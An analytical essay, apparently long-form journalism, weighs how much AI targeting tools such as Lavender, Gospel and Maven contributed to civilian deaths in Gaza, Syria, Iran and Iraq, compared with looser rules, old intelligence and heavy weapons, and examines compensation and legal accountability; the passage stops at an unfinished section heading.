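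The strongest evidence is for the change in how many civilian deaths the IDF permitted. Kingsley reports an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. The newspaper confirmed the orders with officers who knew their content. The IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintains that they were lawful. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths could sometimes be proportionate, but that no army can set a tolerable number in advance for a whole category of targets.

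Even a limit of 20 depended on knowing how many people were in the building. Officers often assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood, which they estimated from mobile phone signals. If 40 people lived in a block before the war and phone use nearby had fallen by 80%, they would estimate that eight people remained. The true number could be 30 if displaced relatives had moved in. Eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so it had little data with which to correct its estimates.

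### New accounts in 2025 and 2026

Later reporting has added detail but has not settled the main dispute. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after the October 2023 attack, and described how faulty data or flawed algorithms could lead to wrong targets.

In October 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published testimony that makes it harder to put all the blame on software, because people can evidently use a weak proxy without a machine suggesting it. According to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, a former intelligence soldier told the paper that untrained reservists had joined the Targeting Directorate to look for low-ranking targets, and that the directorate marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. Other testimony concerns the strike on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari in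 the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023. The army knew he was in a tunnel but not which building he was under, so it destroyed several occupied buildings. It had calculated that about 100 people would be killed or wounded. One of the veterans later put the death toll at about 250.

A newer +972 investigation describes pressure from above to strike more targets, according to a summary by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard that the army had struck 1,500 targets in 48 hours, he reportedly asked why it was not 5,000. The summary adds that the military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, after tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had stood trial. It needs more caution than the original investigation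 would, because its headline calls the Israeli army genocidal.

### Separating the software from the rules, weapons and aims

Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, was a target in two wars. As Kingsley recounts, in 2014 the air force telephoned his neighbours twice and fired a small warning projectile at the roof, and everyone escaped, including him. In October 2023 it dropped a one-ton bomb on his siblings' home without warning, killing him and 20 of his relatives. The army had known about him for years and had identified him correctly both times, but the rules on warnings and civilian deaths had changed.

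The same applies to strikes that did rely on Lavender. Suppose an army attacks 100 listed men at home, ten of them are civilians, and each attack also kills five bystanders. The attacks kill 510 civilians. With a perfect list, the army would cancel ten attacks and 60 of the civilians would live. If it kept the flawed list but killed only one bystander per attack, 400 would live.

Software can still have a large effect by increasing the number of attacks. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that Gospel refilled the target bank fast enough for the bombing to continue without a break. An analyst at RUSI, a London defence institute, at first argued that Gospel played a limited role. After the reports on Lavender, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that the army had used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

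The effects of the software and the looser rules multiply, so there is no correct way to divide the deaths between them. If software triples the number of attacks and looser rules triple the deaths per attack, 100 deaths become 900. Removing either change would leave 300 deaths, so each accounts for 600 of the 900, which adds up to more than the total. In Gaza, permission to bomb the homes of junior fighters was of little use until the army could find thousands of them, and a list of their names would have led to few such attacks under the old rules.

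Heavy bombs added to the toll. Bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds made up 90% of the munitions that Israel dropped in the first two weeks, and officials told the Times that the air force sometimes used one-ton bombs when smaller ones would have been enough. The campaign's aims also mattered. On 9 October 2023 the IDF's spokesman said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". Experts in law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the killing resulted from concerted human decisions, an explanation that fits this evidence better than the idea that the software was out of control.

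### What anonymous witnesses can establish

Testimony from a handful of anonymous witnesses can show that a practice existed, but not how common it was. The officers' accounts are credible partly because they describe their own part in the killing and because several defended it. Reporters for different newspapers also heard similar accounts of Lavender and the limits on civilian deaths. But The Guardian's article relies on the same six officers as +972's, so it is not separate confirmation. One journalist worked on both the Lavender investigation and *Naza*, a documentary based on soldiers' accounts that won a prize at Venice in 2026.

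Some of these claims are better supported than others. The limit of 20 civilians is based on verified orders and a partial official admission. The figure of 20 seconds per review comes from one officer's description of his own work. The 90% accuracy figure comes from a check whose data nobody has published, and outsiders cannot tell what counted as an error.

### Why the death toll cannot isolate AI

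By October 2026 the Gaza Health Ministry had recorded more than 74,000 Palestinians killed in Gaza. The true number is probably higher. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research estimated 100,000 to 126,000 violent deaths by November 2025. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters or record whether software proposed a target, and its total includes deaths from shelling and ground combat as well as air strikes.

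Even an exact figure for the civilian share of deaths would not show how often the software was wrong, and the available estimates differ. In May 2024 Netanyahu gave figures that implied a share of about 53%. In May 2025 a classified Israeli database listed 8,900 fighters by name as dead or probably dead. The ministry's total was then about 53,000, which would put the civilian share at 83%. The IDF disputes these numbers, and the database leaves out fighters whom the IDF could not name. A share of 83% could result if every strike killed one correctly identified fighter and five bystanders. It could also result if every strike killed its target and one bystander, and two-thirds of the targets were civilians.

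## Two reconstructed strikes, Barisha in 2019 and Minab in 2026

Death totals don't separate the effects of software from those of rules and weapons. For a single strike, reporters can sometimes trace the decision from person to person and ask whether it would have been different without the software. They have come closest to doing this for two American strikes, one near Barisha, Syria, in 2019 and one on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

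### A vehicle near Barisha

One night in October 2019, a Syrian farm worker named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. About 300 metres away, US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. The Americans had pointed most of their surveillance at the compound, and the people watching missed the friends' vehicle. Maven's image recognition detected it, Shabibi writes, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, tore off his right arm and maimed his left hand. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, but never released the results.

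The detail about Maven comes only from Katrina Manson's 2026 book, published seven years after the raid. If it is right, it ties the software to particular deaths more directly than anything in the Somali data. Without Maven, the Americans might have noticed the vehicle a minute later, or not at all.

Yet the software correctly detected a vehicle, and anyone scoring Maven's accuracy that night would have counted the detection as a success. The commander had to decide what a vehicle so close to the raid meant. With troops on the ground, the commander had good reason to fear reinforcements and may have had very little time. But the same detection could have saved the men if it had led someone to keep a camera on them for longer. The helicopter crew in Afghanistan did this and realised that two supposed bombers were children.

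### A label that had once been correct

The trouble in Minab began with an old record of the building that housed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. The building had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) show it inside the base's perimeter in 2013. By 2016, new walls and three gates separated it from the base. Images from 2017 and 2018 show grounds and walls painted like those of other schools in the area. Reuters found that the school had its own website, and it also appeared in Iranian business listings.

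The fullest reconstruction is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. It draws on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said the main military intelligence database, which staff use to develop targets, still classified the site as an IRGC facility in 2026.

At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to that database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry. Accounts differ on what the analyst understood. The Los Angeles Times describes remarks about changes at the site, while the Associated Press's *As the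 Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites an official who said the analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference matters because a note about a new wall, for example, is easy to overlook even when it reaches the right person.

Old target data was a familiar problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* dates the main database, MIDB, to the 1980s. Staff still enter much of its data by hand, and its automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

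Removing AI would not have helped at this stage, since no account suggests that software wrote the label or lost the note. An ordinary link between two databases might have been enough. AI could have helped by searching every available source for anything that contradicted the label, but only if it had access to the tool that held the note or to the public internet.

### Warnings, and a list of 1,000 targets

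Messages in the database warned that some Iranian records were badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings, three people familiar with the decisions told CNN. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek version of the network's earlier report, adds that a senior officer had to approve a site with a flagged record before it could be added to the strike list.

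According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was therefore more than ten years old. That order makes sense because a missile launcher can drive away overnight. But buildings can change use, and an officer who sees the same warning on many records has little reason to worry about any one of them.

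The New York Times found that some staff had also used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Commercial images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and painted lines where pupils assembled, so either the military's images were older than reported or nobody recognised what they showed.

Staff used Maven to turn these records into a plan. They entered the Minab site under its old label, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each served the operation's aims, but with Maven much of this took several minutes. The wider review had once taken weeks or months. This time the military had a few days, in which it reassessed and approved more than 1,000 targets, according to Berliner Zeitung's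 *Palantir-KI Maven*.

Preparing a target list faster can lead to more strikes on civilian buildings even if the software adds no errors. Staff could have made the list more accurate by spending the hours they saved on checking old records, but instead the military had far more targets to check in far less time. If one record in 500 wrongly labelled a civilian building as military (an invented rate), a campaign against 100 targets would have a little less than a one-in-five chance of hitting at least one such building, while a campaign against 1,000 would hit two on average.

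A shorter list might not have spared this school. The IRGC's navy was a high priority for the military, and the attack damaged or destroyed at least 12 other structures on the base, so planners would probably have kept the site on a list of a few hundred. But they would have had longer to examine it. To use invented numbers again, if checking a building's current use takes two hours, 50 analysts could check 1,000 buildings in one 40-hour week.

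Whether the military could spare that week depends on who set the deadline. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets differs from haste in response to an attack, especially when the side striking them has chosen to start the war. A commander could reply that delay risks losing surprise, and the base housed a missile brigade that could have threatened ships. Those are reasons to strike the base on the first day, but much weaker reasons to strike every building with an old record that same morning, because staff could have left the doubtful ones for later.

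The pace of attacks has not brought a quick victory either. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. So far, this war does not support the argument that more attacks save lives by shortening a war.

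### Three dozen people relied on one record

People reviewed the target at every stage. Berliner Zeitung, citing the Bloomberg investigation, reports that about three dozen people were involved before the first missile launched, including analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Lawyers examined whether the target was lawful, and specialists estimated the civilian harm. The responsible commander had to decide whether the intelligence and the precautions were sufficient, and concluded that both were.

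The reviewers were likely to miss the mistake together because they relied on the same label for the building. If 36 reviewers had each had an independent 10% chance of noticing it, all of them would have missed it only about 2% of the time. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility can reason correctly and conclude that it is a lawful target, and a specialist will estimate few civilian deaths for the same reason. A reviewer could have caught the error only by looking for evidence beyond the label.

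Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. If their account is right, the staff took the lack of a warning as reassurance, an error that the test at West Point could not measure.

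This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the databases already marked old records, it is unclear why staff would need Maven to do so. Commanders may have seen the warnings and overridden them, after which people further along the chain saw only a target on an approved list. Or Maven may have displayed the record without its warning. No public account settles this. If the warnings did reach the people who approved the strike, a better warning from Maven might not have stopped them either.

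The best argument that AI made a difference in Minab is that staff overestimated Maven, and without it some might have checked the site themselves. This is far from certain, because earlier reviewers had repeatedly looked at the building without changing its label.

One human safeguard was missing, and a second may have been. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one and partly because commanders had left the team out of the planning. Such reviews were optional but had become routine. A review would have mapped the civilian surroundings and looked for civilians on the site, though Bloomberg leaves open whether this would have exposed the error. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Centcom used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan,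 the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

### The morning of the strike

The war began at about 9.45 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. At around 10 the school's staff began calling parents to collect their children, and at around 10.15 the government closed all schools. A satellite image taken at 10.23 shows the school still undamaged, according to Amnesty International. Iranian officials say the strike happened at 10.45, but a teacher who survived puts the first explosion at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later.

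Most accounts describe two Tomahawk cruise missiles, but a spokesman for Iran's education ministry and the legal analysis in Just Security both put the number of strikes at three. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that a teacher and the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the next missile hit that area too.

The US Navy fires Tomahawks from ships at set coordinates, so no pilot was above the school to see children in the yard. Protective software that scans live video for passers-by could have helped only if the military had been watching the site that morning. The missiles hit the school and its grounds because planners had listed the school as a target. They did not stray from the base, whose nearest damaged building was about 74 metres away. A Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge of the case told Military Times that the main problem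 was how close the base was to the school, but the two sites' shared history is a better explanation because it accounts for the wrong label.

The strike killed 157 to 168 people, according to the most careful count (Airwars, 2026). Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under.

Sources differ on the Minab death toll for several reasons. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that Iranian authorities told the New York Times early on that at least 175 people had died, and state media soon settled on 168. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, after forensic staff used DNA to identify many of the bodies. The 156 include a six-month-old fetus and 120 children, all of them pupils. A seven-year-old boy remained missing even after DNA tests.

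CNN cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, or 182 people. Other outlets cite the same media for 168 deaths in all, so someone may have mistaken that total for the number of children.

Independent investigators could not visit the site. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and bereaved families feared punishment for talking to foreigners. The Iranian government also used the dead children in its propaganda, a reason to treat its figures with caution. But it reduced the toll in April, which a government trying to inflate the number is unlikely to have done, and Airwars matched most of the prosecutor's names with independent sources.

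### Human error, AI error or both

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that within three weeks of the strike, former officials were arguing that AI was not at fault. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on American lists for years. By their account, analysts failed to spot the changes in satellite images or to add public information about the school to the database. They argued that AI was unlikely to make such a mistake, and that a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented it.

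The officials who spoke to Bloomberg months later also blamed old intelligence, but they added over-reliance on AI, the compressed schedule and staff cuts as causes. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines do, because Albergotti's sources explain how the false label came about, while the inquiry also covers why nobody caught it before the launch. The later account deserves more weight on why nobody caught the label, since Albergotti's sources spoke before the Pentagon's investigator submitted any findings. Even Albergotti quotes Shanahan on the danger of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting short human review.

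NDTV's headline overstates the AI's role by putting an AI kill chain "behind" the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. It is also unclear what the AI contributed to the recommendation. The Decoder writes that the language model Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes the model as scanning and summarising documents. If it only summarised, it may have repeated the false label without playing any part in choosing the site.

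A Palantir spokesperson quoted in the Los Angeles Times said that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicates its software caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to rely on them in ways that differ from the contract.

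The denial is plausible as far as the contract goes. If nobody asked Palantir to build a check for stale data, Maven did not malfunction by lacking one. But a product can be dangerous without malfunctioning if its users believe it performs a check that it doesn't. Palantir had staff at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, but Bloomberg does not report whether any of them knew of the belief and corrected it.

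All of these people have interests in the matter. Palantir sells Maven, an officer who approved a bad target would rather blame the software, and former members of the civilian-harm teams have reason to stress the cuts. Their accounts may still be accurate, but agreement between people with opposed interests is especially valuable. All sides agree that the intelligence was out of date, but they disagree about how much the software contributed.

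### The Kabul strike as a comparison

People can make a similar mistake without such software. On 29 August 2021 an American Hellfire missile killed ten civilians in Kabul after US forces misidentified their target. Poor video contributed to the mistake, and no account cited here attributes the mistake to AI. The Pentagon admitted responsibility in less than a month.

The Kabul strike is therefore good evidence that removing AI would not end such deaths. It is weaker evidence about Minab, because the errors arose differently. In the Kabul strike, people misread what they saw and better image recognition might have helped, whereas the images needed for Minab had existed for years. NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer match to Minab, because planners there also misidentified a fixed building, long before Maven.

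Neither comparison shows whether AI makes these errors more or less common.

### The checks that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This supports the former officials' claim that AI could help catch such errors. It also suggests that the check was technically feasible, or nearly so, before the war, and that the military had adopted Maven without it.

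Companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause, so the update does not amount to an admission of fault. The phrase "some anomalies" also gives little indication of the update's value. An outsider would need to know how many wrong labels the new check misses and how many false alarms it raises. If it flags 300 of 1,000 targets, a hurried commander could bypass its warnings as easily as the ones in the old database.

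How people use the check also matters. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice something odd in the last day or two before a strike can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images in detail. This depends on someone becoming suspicious first, and in Minab nobody appears to have done so. Software could instead compare images of every fixed target by default and block approval until an analyst had explained each new wall, gate or playground. This would probably have held up approval of the strike on the school, whose markings had been visible since 2018, but commanders would have had to accept a target list that took longer to produce or had fewer targets.

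Much of this reconstruction depends on anonymous sources. Outsiders can check the satellite images, the missile fragments and the names of the dead, but not the accounts of bypassed warnings, misplaced trust in Maven and a missing civilian-harm review. Some of the same officials may have spoken to several outlets. Cohen's sources also say that Centcom has restricted access to the interviews with those involved and, by early July, had not requested the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. UN investigators have found reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime, but they did not have the Pentagon's files.

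By early December 2026, the Pentagon had apparently not released its own report, which its investigator submitted in April. The report could establish what the analyst wrote in 2019, who overrode the warnings, and whether the officers who approved the target could see in Maven how old the target's record was.

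## Who pays after a strike

Nine months after the strike on their children's school, the families in Minab are still waiting for an official account. The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, an Iraqi student killed in an American air strike in February 2024, received a two-line answer by letter and has borne nearly all the costs of his death. His appears to be the first civilian death that any military has admitted in strikes for which it had said AI helped find the targets.

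### A student in al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Centcom's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. Moore added that a person checked every step involving AI and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

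Al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, had stepped out of his house in al-Qaim, near the Syrian border, after hearing noise overhead. A missile hit a parked car a few metres away. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), his brother Anmar says it took two days to gather al-Rawi's remains. Their mother has since had a heart attack. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered the family 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairing the house.

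The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) accepts that the strike killed one civilian man. The unit involved had not visited the site or interviewed witnesses, but airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike. A payment to the family was "under consideration". The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) quotes the letter, which expresses sympathy but does not accept responsibility or explain what happened. More than a year after the letter, Anmar said the United States had paid nothing, and Centcom declined to comment.

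Most sources in Airwars's case file describe Al-Rawi as a civilian, but one lists him among the dead of a militia brigade, so Airwars includes him only in its maximum count of civilian deaths. This is a rare case in which the US military accepted a civilian death that Airwars had left out of its minimum count.

### Why the missing record matters

When the reporters asked whether AI had played a part, a Centcom spokesperson first said there was no indication of it at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. That is hard to believe, because the Defense Department dates al-Rawi's death to the night of those strikes. It is more plausible that Centcom does not know whether an algorithm picked this target.

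No public evidence shows that Maven made a mistake. Residents told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons in the neighbourhood, so the software may have found a real military target and al-Rawi may have died as a bystander. But Centcom cannot rule out a software error if it does not know what the software contributed. Jessica Dorsey told The Independent that the reply implies the military keeps no record that would let it trace how a target was selected.

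An army cannot learn from its software's repeated errors unless investigators record whether software flagged the target. Suppose the software often mistakes water tankers for rocket launchers. Without that record, investigators will treat each driver's death as a separate accident, and nobody will retrain the model. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to select targets.

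The US military can pay a family without knowing whether AI was involved, so the missing record does not explain why the al-Rawis went unpaid. But a family that had to prove negligence, or a government that wanted a supplier to share the cost, would need to know what the software displayed and who relied on it.

### Payments that nobody has to make

The US military calls its payments to civilians ex gratia, meaning it makes them as a favour. It describes them as "not required by law, not an admission of wrongdoing", and not meant to compensate a family for its loss. Commanders decide whether a payment is appropriate and consistent with the mission.

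The Pentagon seldom pays for civilian harm. Congress authorised $3 million a year for such payments, but the Pentagon made none in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022, according to Just Security. In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, accepts that three strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians. In each case it states that payment was "determined to not be appropriate", without giving a reason. A year's $3 million would have come to about $19,600 for each person killed. The report also gives conflicting figures for the strike in Saada, with 68 killed and 47 injured in a table but 47 killed and 68 injured in the text below it.

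Some victims may be refused payment because of where they live. The title of the payment rules listed on the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* page includes the phrase "Friendly Civilians". A family in enemy-held territory may find it hard to qualify, although people there are the most likely to be bombed.

Outside pressure sometimes leads a military to recognise a victim. In December 2023, 14 Somali and 10 international rights groups asked the Pentagon to compensate the family of Luul and Mariam, the woman and child killed in Somalia in 2018, according to The Intercept (2024). Civil society groups sent AFRICOM new information about the strike. AFRICOM re-examined its footage, interviewed more people and in 2025 accepted that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The Department of War report that records his death does not mention a payment.

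### Jamaame and the standard of proof

On 15 November 2025, a man named Mohamed ran to the ruins of his son's house in Jamaame, in southern Somalia, and found the bodies of his pregnant daughter-in-law and her four sons, aged four to ten. elDiarioAR's *Asesinados al volver del colegio* recounts this from the Guardian's investigation. AFRICOM has not acknowledged any of these deaths, and no account cited here establishes whether AI helped select the targets.

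AFRICOM's test, "more likely than not", is the usual standard in civil courts. It is hard to apply in Jamaame because American aircraft and Somali ground troops attacked together. One witness in Drop Site News' *U.S. Airstrikes, Somali Troops Killed at Least Seven Children* saw mortar fire from across the river and about six bombs from the air, and does not know who killed his wife and seven-month-old daughter.

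Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 45% chance that an American bomb killed a particular child, a 45% chance that a Somali mortar did, and a 10% chance that al-Shabaab did. There is then a 90% chance that one of the two allies killed the child, but neither ally meets the test on its own. American casualty reports count only deaths from weapons that US forces operated, so they would exclude a death from a mortar fired by a militia that US forces trained.

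The result also depends on who judges the evidence. In al-Qaim and Yemen, the US military accepted civilian deaths without interviewing any witnesses, relying largely on its own imagery and intelligence. There were witnesses in Jamaame, but UA.News reports that AFRICOM has not said whether it spoke to survivors, relatives or hospital staff. AFRICOM may be right about some of the deaths, because the evidence is mixed. But as long as the attacker alone judges the evidence, a family whose testimony it discounts has nowhere to appeal. One Jamaame mother's son still has a metal fragment near his thigh, and doctors have warned that removing it could paralyse him.

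### The official response to Minab

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. On 13 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, led by a general from outside Centcom. This kind of administrative inquiry can establish facts and recommend discipline, but it must refer suspected crimes to criminal investigators.

The general submitted findings in April. A defence official told CNN that the causes needed further examination because the mistakes went back years. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports two explanations for why the usual intelligence review had not taken place. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an intelligence assessment had contradicted Trump's claims about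 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

More than 120 Democrats in Congress asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a possible war crime. In June, Trump said, "I don't think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that in July more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified account within a week, along with a plan to prevent a recurrence. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. The senators belonged to the minority party, which cannot force the Pentagon to release anything. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not appear before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

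The army did finish its inquiry into the Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait one day after the Minab strike. In mid-November it briefed at least three of the families in person, one of them for about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Several relatives still complained that nobody had been held to account. The families in Minab have had no briefing, though the soldiers' deaths may have been simpler to investigate.

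On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. The mission said the United States struck while "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object, as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

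"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires, and the finding is not binding. The mission interviewed 73 people for its report, which also covers abuses by Iran's government. The United States did not answer its requests for information. According to the Straits Times, the mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. American officials instead described an outdated label. Both could have contributed, and the Pentagon's files could show whether they did.

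The mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council called for full reparations to victims. The United States rejected the mission's report without addressing its evidence. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said that the United States had left the council and gave the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

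### What the law provides

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever tools they use. Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that if those forces break the law of war, the state owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The state owes this even if no individual is guilty of a crime. If US forces could feasibly have checked the Minab building and didn't, the United States owes reparation even if everyone involved believed the building was a naval facility.

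But the law does not entitle the family of someone killed in a lawful attack to reparation. Centcom found no errors in the vetting of the strike that killed al-Rawi or in the estimate of civilian harm. If that is correct, his family has no legal claim to reparation, although they have lost as much as they would have in an unlawful attack.

Convicting an individual is harder, because the prosecution has to prove a state of mind. A war crime requires a wilful act, and international tribunals have generally taken "wilful" to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. The UN mission also used this reading when it found that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The US military generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately, and its manual treats mere poor judgement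 as insufficient. An officer who never saw a warning about old data was probably careless at most, but one who saw it and bypassed it to save time could be reckless, so it matters who overrode the database warnings before Minab.

American military law has no separate list of war crimes, so prosecutors must use ordinary offences such as murder, which fit a mistaken air strike badly. The blog Lawyers, Guns and Money (2026) suggests using Article 92 of the military code, which punishes neglect of duty and does not require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. Past practice gives little reason to expect even an Article 92 charge. Kumar writes that after the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the military imposed minor discipline and said it reserved the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. The International Criminal Court accepts cases against individuals, but neither the United States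 nor Iran has joined it.

Victims can rarely sue. The US law that allows negligence claims against the government excludes claims arising from wartime combat or from harm suffered abroad. State immunity generally prevents courts in other countries from hearing claims over a foreign army's conduct in war. The US combat exclusion has also protected suppliers. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the US government and companies that had built the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims, reasoning that the exclusion would mean little if victims could sue the weapon's makers instead. A supplier of targeting software could use the same defence.

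The families eventually got money another way, after Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay them about $62 million without admitting liability. A government can pay a large sum for a mistaken attack before a court rules, but this settlement came eight years after the attack and depended on a state willing to sue.

### Does AI leave nobody responsible?

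Some philosophers and lawyers argue that AI creates a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. They first made the argument about autonomous weapons, but it can also be applied to software that advises people. In that version, the engineer did not choose the target, and the analyst followed a tool that superiors had approved. The commander could not see how the software had reached its result, and the company had warned that it was not responsible for the data. Each did something that looks reasonable on its own, so none of them had the state of mind that a crime requires.

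Speed makes these excuses more believable. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) casts doubt on whether a person under pressure to approve many targets can meet the legal duties that come with approving them. If they can't, blaming the last person to approve a target may be unfair, because the people who set the pace and bought the software left that person no time to check.

The reply is that someone chose to use the software, and the law already covers that choice. Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), argues that feeding a targeting system outdated data would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions. She says such platforms can already flag old data, though later reports that Palantir added new checks after the strike make it less certain that Maven could. On this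 view, a commander who relies on a system without knowing its error rate takes a risk and has to answer for it, and the lack of convictions is a failure of enforcement.

The reply is mostly right for software that advises people. No one has reported that targeting AI was used in the bombing of the Kunduz hospital, yet the bombing led to no criminal trial. Investigators knew who had been involved and the military chose light penalties, so a gap in the law did not prevent a trial.

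AI can still make enforcement harder. Bo warns that systems whose workings are hard to trace could seriously hamper an investigation, and a missing record, as in al-Rawi's case, removes evidence a prosecutor would need. Sometimes a civilian will die even though everyone took reasonable care. Criminal law should not punish those involved for an honest mistake, but the state can still pay the family.

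### Moving the cost back

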